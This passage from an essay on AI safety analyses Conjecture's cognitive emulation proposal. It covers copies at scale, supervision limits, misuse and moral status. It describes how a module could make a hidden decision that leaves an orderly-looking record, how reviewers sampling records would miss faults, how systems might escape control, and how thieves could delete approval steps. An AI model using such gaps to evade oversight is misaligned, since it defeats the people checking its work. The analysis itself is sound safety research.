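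The builders of a cognitive emulation decide what information passes between its steps, which is an advantage over a single language model. If the step that approves a loan receives only the applicant's income and debts, it cannot use the applicant's name. But a model inside one step can still make a decision meant for a later step. Suppose one module lists the relevant clauses in a contract and a second decides whether the customer gets a refund. If the first module is told what the dispute is about, it may in effect decide against a refund and list only the clauses that support this. The record will look orderly, although the real decision was made inside the first module, where builders cannot inspect the reasoning. Builders could hide the dispute from that module, but it might then be unable to identify the relevant clauses.

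### Whether limited parts make a limited whole

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of AI agents that produces a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to find trends, and a coordinator combines the results. No single agent could write the report, so testing them one at a time would not reveal that the group can. The researchers think that human-level general AI might first appear this way, spread across many limited agents, and that people might not recognise it immediately.

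A cognitive emulation gets its abilities from this sort of combination. If 50 modules can call one another in any order, there are 50⁵, or more than 300 million, possible sequences of five calls, which is too many for anyone to test.

Builders may not have to test the possible sequences of calls, because they can limit the system's effects. If the system can reach the bank's payment system only with a person's approval, no sequence of calls can make a payment without it, although the person still has to read what they approve. This works well for payments but much less well for advice, since a system that can only talk to people may still persuade them to do something harmful.

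The parts may also fail together without gaining any new ability. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default". Agents may understand the task in conflicting ways, agree too soon on a wrong answer, or reuse one another's faulty results. In the pharmacist's case, one module might record a patient's weight in pounds and the next read it as kilograms. Each would be doing its own job correctly, but the patient would get more than twice the right dose.

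Learning also makes a system's later abilities hard to predict. Someone who completely understood a two-year-old's brain would know what the child could do now, but not what she could do at thirty. In *Questions about Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, three readers asked how Conjecture would forecast a system's later abilities. The company promised a follow-up within a couple of weeks, and a later commenter asked whether it still planned one. A system that never changes avoids this problem, but if a system stores new programs as it works, its builders would have to check its limits again after each addition.

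#### Limits on combinations of abilities

In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz proposes limiting which abilities an AI system combines, instead of its overall ability, so that a safe system would be very capable in some areas and deliberately incapable in others. For example, a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs needs to understand the medical literature and design experiments, but it does not need to be good at persuading people or copying itself to other computers. Without those skills, it would have trouble escaping control.

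The builders of a cognitive emulation choose which skills to include, so they could try to leave out dangerous ones. But this conflicts with the idea of a human range of abilities, because an ordinary person who can run a laboratory can also lie, flatter and copy files. A language model used for the intuitive steps will already contain a great deal of information about all three. In some work, the useful and dangerous skills are also the same, since a program that finds security flaws in order to repair them can also find them for a thief.

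Mateusz also distinguishes a model from the larger system that contains it. Tools can expand what the model can do and monitoring can restrict it, so the limits have to apply to the whole system. He argues that builders must understand a field well before they can set such limits, which rules out automating AI safety research as a whole, though perhaps not some of its subtasks. Conjecture hoped to use its bounded systems to speed up that research.

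### A thousand copies at ten times human speed

Even a perfect limit on what one system can do places no limit on how many copies run or how fast. If N copies each work s times as fast as a person for t years, the amount of work they do is:

W = N × s × t

A thousand copies running at ten times human speed would do 10,000 person-years of work in a year, though no copy would ever take a step that a competent person could not have taken. This figure assumes that the copies work only as many hours as people do, about 2,000 a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so copies that never stopped would do about 44,000 person-years of work.

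At the earlier estimate of 8 to 16 chips per copy of a leading AI model, 1,000 copies would need 8,000 to 16,000 chips, fewer than the 20,000 needed for a single brain emulation. If each copy worked at ten times human speed on that hardware, the work a human does in an hour would cost $1.60 to $3.20.

The copies would not finish every project 10,000 times sooner, however. Suppose a project takes one person 100 years and a share q of the work has to happen in order. The time needed is:

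T = (100 / s) × (q + (1 − q) / N)

The copies finish in under four days if all the work can happen in parallel, but they need about a year if a tenth of it has to be done in sequence. Laboratory experiments would slow them further, since cells grow at the same rate however fast the scientist thinks. Nearly identical copies may also gain less from working together than a mixed group of specialists would.

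*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) treats that last point as an open question. It also suggests a rough bar for superintelligence: the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do so at least ten times faster. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000, the experts do 200,000 person-years of work. The 1,000 copies would need about four and a half years to match that, so they would miss the one-year limit. Five thousand copies could meet it if they coordinated perfectly and the work could be divided among them. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of much faster human-level systems would amount to superintelligence.

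Supervision becomes difficult well before that point. If each of the 1,000 copies does ten hours of work every hour and files one record for each hour of work, people receive 10,000 records an hour. Spending six minutes on each would take 1,000 reviewers. Ten reviewers could check a random 1 percent. If one record in a thousand contained a serious fault, ten faulty records would arrive every hour, and the reviewers would see about one every ten hours.

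Limiting the number of copies and their speed is the obvious safeguard, but one critic of Conjecture's proposal saw a dilemma in it. A single copy at human speed is about as useful as an employee, and companies can already hire employees. A thousand copies at a thousand times human speed would be a different kind of system and would need its own safety argument. A few dozen cheap copies with attentive supervisors could still be well worth having, but they would probably not outpace the rest of the world's AI research, which is the use that matters most for Conjecture's plan.

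### Whether society can handle human-level systems

Conjecture's safety argument relies on society's long experience with people of ordinary ability. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, objected that people have not learned to build reliably safe institutions. Companies and some organisations founded to make AI safe are racing to build AI that their own leaders consider dangerous. Dai pointed out that Conjecture was withholding technical details because of that race.

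Another commenter replied that institutions have improved. Food companies no longer routinely put poison in their products, as some did in Victorian times, and medicine now does more good than harm. This is a fair defence of institutions in general, but those improvements took many decades and many deaths. The reply also does not answer Dai's example, because existing laws have done little to stop powerful organisations from competing to build dangerous technology. Giving each of those organisations thousands of tireless human-level workers could speed up that competition.

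Institutions also depend on human limits that nobody thinks of as safeguards. *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation* points out that people need hours to write a document and may take a week to answer an email. A system that did both in seconds would exceed human limits even if it reasoned like a human. The post compares this to radio, which let propagandists address millions at once and may have helped totalitarian governments take power. It also gives the example of protests under a dictatorship, which police can usually break up while they are small because people need time to spread the word. If AI systems could organise a large protest almost instantly, a dictatorship might become much less stable. That might be welcome, but the same speed would help people plotting against a democracy.

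The post concedes that cognitive emulations might change society more gently than other human-level AI would. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) similarly argues that AI kept below set limits would still be disruptive, but that good governance could manage the disruption.

#### The unknown top of the human range

Nobody knows how far human ability extends. People became much better at arithmetic, with the same brains, after someone invented a way of writing numbers in which a digit's position shows its value. A cognitive emulation might discover a comparable method in a more dangerous field. It would still reason in human steps, but the results could be far outside what existing laws were made for.

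People can't always follow another person's reasoning. Someone who knew no physics could have watched Einstein's every thought without understanding any of it. Supervisors might likewise be unable to understand the record of a brilliant system's reasoning. Builders could avoid this by aiming for ordinary competence and allowing only methods that their reviewers already know. The systems would then be suitable for routine work such as checking invoices, but less likely to make the breakthroughs in AI safety that Conjecture wanted from them.

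### What happens without human values

The main attraction of brain emulation was that the copy would keep the person's values. Cognitive emulation gives this up, and Conjecture, which proposed it, expects builders to remove most emotions, values and desires. Some readers of the proposal missed this change. One thought that systems that escaped their makers' control would probably not want to wipe out humanity, because they would have something like human values. Another replied that the systems would think in a human-like way, which might make them easier to contain, but would not necessarily have human values.

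Leaving human emotions and motives out of a cognitive emulation has benefits. A system with no ambition or resentment has no obvious reason to deceive its operators, and one that does not fear deletion has no reason to resist it. But leaving them out also removes a safeguard, which is human reluctance to take part in wrongdoing. A large fraud or a coup needs the help of many people, some of whom may refuse, delay or tell a journalist. A thousand cognitive emulations would have only their explicit rules to stop them, and a rule against forging signatures would not cover an instruction to discard a particular person's complaints.

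It may also not be possible to remove desires so neatly. Conjecture cites employees as evidence that people can work towards almost any goal. Critics replied that an employer usually changes a worker's incentives but leaves the worker's own goals unchanged. An accountant checks invoices because she wants her salary, the respect of her colleagues or a quiet afternoon. Without these desires, it is unclear what would direct her attention or make her persist.

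For narrow work, the task can probably give the system enough direction. To choose a chess move, it needs no goal beyond winning the game. Running a company is much harder because it involves thousands of small judgements about what matters, such as whether to keep a loyal supplier who has become expensive. A human user could make those judgements but would slow the system to human speed. A language model could make them quickly, but its values would come from training. Developers would then still have to give a trained AI the right values, because one of the system's black boxes would contain one.

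### Misuse and competition

Conjecture accepts that a malicious or careless user could still cause a disaster. It presents cognitive emulation as a way to make safe use possible, and says the approach is not a solution to misuse.

An understandable design may make some kinds of misuse easier. Someone who stole a brain emulation could threaten it or run many copies, but would struggle to make it more intelligent, and the emulated person might refuse to help. Someone who stole a cognitive emulation could see what each part does, and could delete the step that requires a person's approval or the rule that makes the system refuse. Leahy said in an interview that a cognitive emulation could probably be made superhumanly intelligent simply by changing some settings, and that the safety case would then fail, with fatal results.

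He therefore assumed that the technology's owners would keep it secure and work closely with governments. The owners could use it to produce great wealth and offer other people a share in return for not building AGI. One critic replied that this would put Conjecture in much the same position as other AI companies that ask the public to trust them with powerful technology. Outsiders cannot trust a design they are not allowed to see. Publishing it would solve that problem but also show rivals how to build the system and remove its limits. Independent inspectors with access to the design might be a workable compromise, provided they could also check which version the company was running.

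Competitors also have reasons to ignore the limits, since a system kept at human level will usually be less useful than one without that limit. Mateusz describes the same problem with an older proposal called tool AI, in which a system gives advice and people carry it out. Autonomous systems are often more profitable, so users have an incentive to let the system act on its own, and the line between advising and acting is vague enough for them to claim that it only advises. If one bank drops human approval for small loans and gains customers, other banks will want to do the same, and each could still call its system a cognitive emulation.

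Mateusz hopes that a convincing demonstration of bounded AI would weaken the belief that companies must race towards superintelligence. It might persuade customers who mainly want reliable office software, but it is less likely to persuade a company or government that wants superintelligence for its own sake. The last premise therefore probably requires enforceable laws.

### Whether a cognitive emulation could suffer

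Cognitive emulation avoids the clearest moral problems with copying brains. No volunteer dies for a scan, and nobody has to guess whether a damaged copy of a human brain is in pain. As far as anyone can tell, a faulty early system, such as one built to check invoices, does not suffer.

Whether the system could have feelings depends on which of the theories of consciousness discussed earlier is right. If consciousness requires living tissue or special hardware, neither kind of emulation would be conscious on an ordinary computer. If it depends on functional organisation, the case for consciousness is much weaker for a cognitive emulation than for a brain emulation, because a cognitive emulation keeps only a small part of the brain's organisation. Even so, under global workspace theory, modules that share one record and use it to reason and report might come close to being conscious.

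A conscious system suffers only if something feels bad to it. The best reason to think a cognitive emulation would not suffer is that its builders intend to leave out fear, pain and frustrated desire. But they might later put some unpleasant states back. For example, if a system needed something like shame to behave as decently as a human clerk, they might add a state with the same function, and on some theories that state would be unpleasant. The language models inside the system also raise the same moral questions as language models used elsewhere.

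The builders of a cognitive emulation would at least know where to look for any part that does what pain does in people, such as taking over attention after damage and driving efforts to make the pain stop. A faithful brain emulation would have such a part from the start, but a cognitive emulation would have one only if someone added it or it arose inside a black box.

With enough copies, even a small chance that each one matters morally could be important. Suppose a brain emulation running at human speed has a 50 percent chance of mattering as much as a person. One year of its life then counts, in expectation, as half a year of human experience. The 1,000 fast copies would live through 10,000 years in the same time, if experience keeps pace with work, so a 1 in 20,000 chance that each matters as much as a person would give the same expected total. Nobody can estimate such a small probability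 with any confidence. Removing the brain therefore makes the worry much weaker for each copy but doesn't settle it for a large population.

### The three routes compared

| | Brain emulation | Cognitive emulation | Trained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of trust | An accurate copying process and the character of the person copied | A design that people can inspect | Tests of behaviour, and partial knowledge of what happens inside |
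| Main failure | The copy differs from the person in ways nobody notices, or the person was a bad choice | Black boxes or combinations of parts do more than the builders expected | Training produces goals or methods that the developers did not intend |
| Misuse | Owners coerce or mass-copy a person, who may resist | Users remove the limits, and the system has no values of its own to make it refuse | Users get round the safeguards on very general abilities |
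| Moral stakes | High: possible suffering, death and loss of identity | Probably low for each copy, but uncertain across many | Uncertain, with very large numbers of copies |
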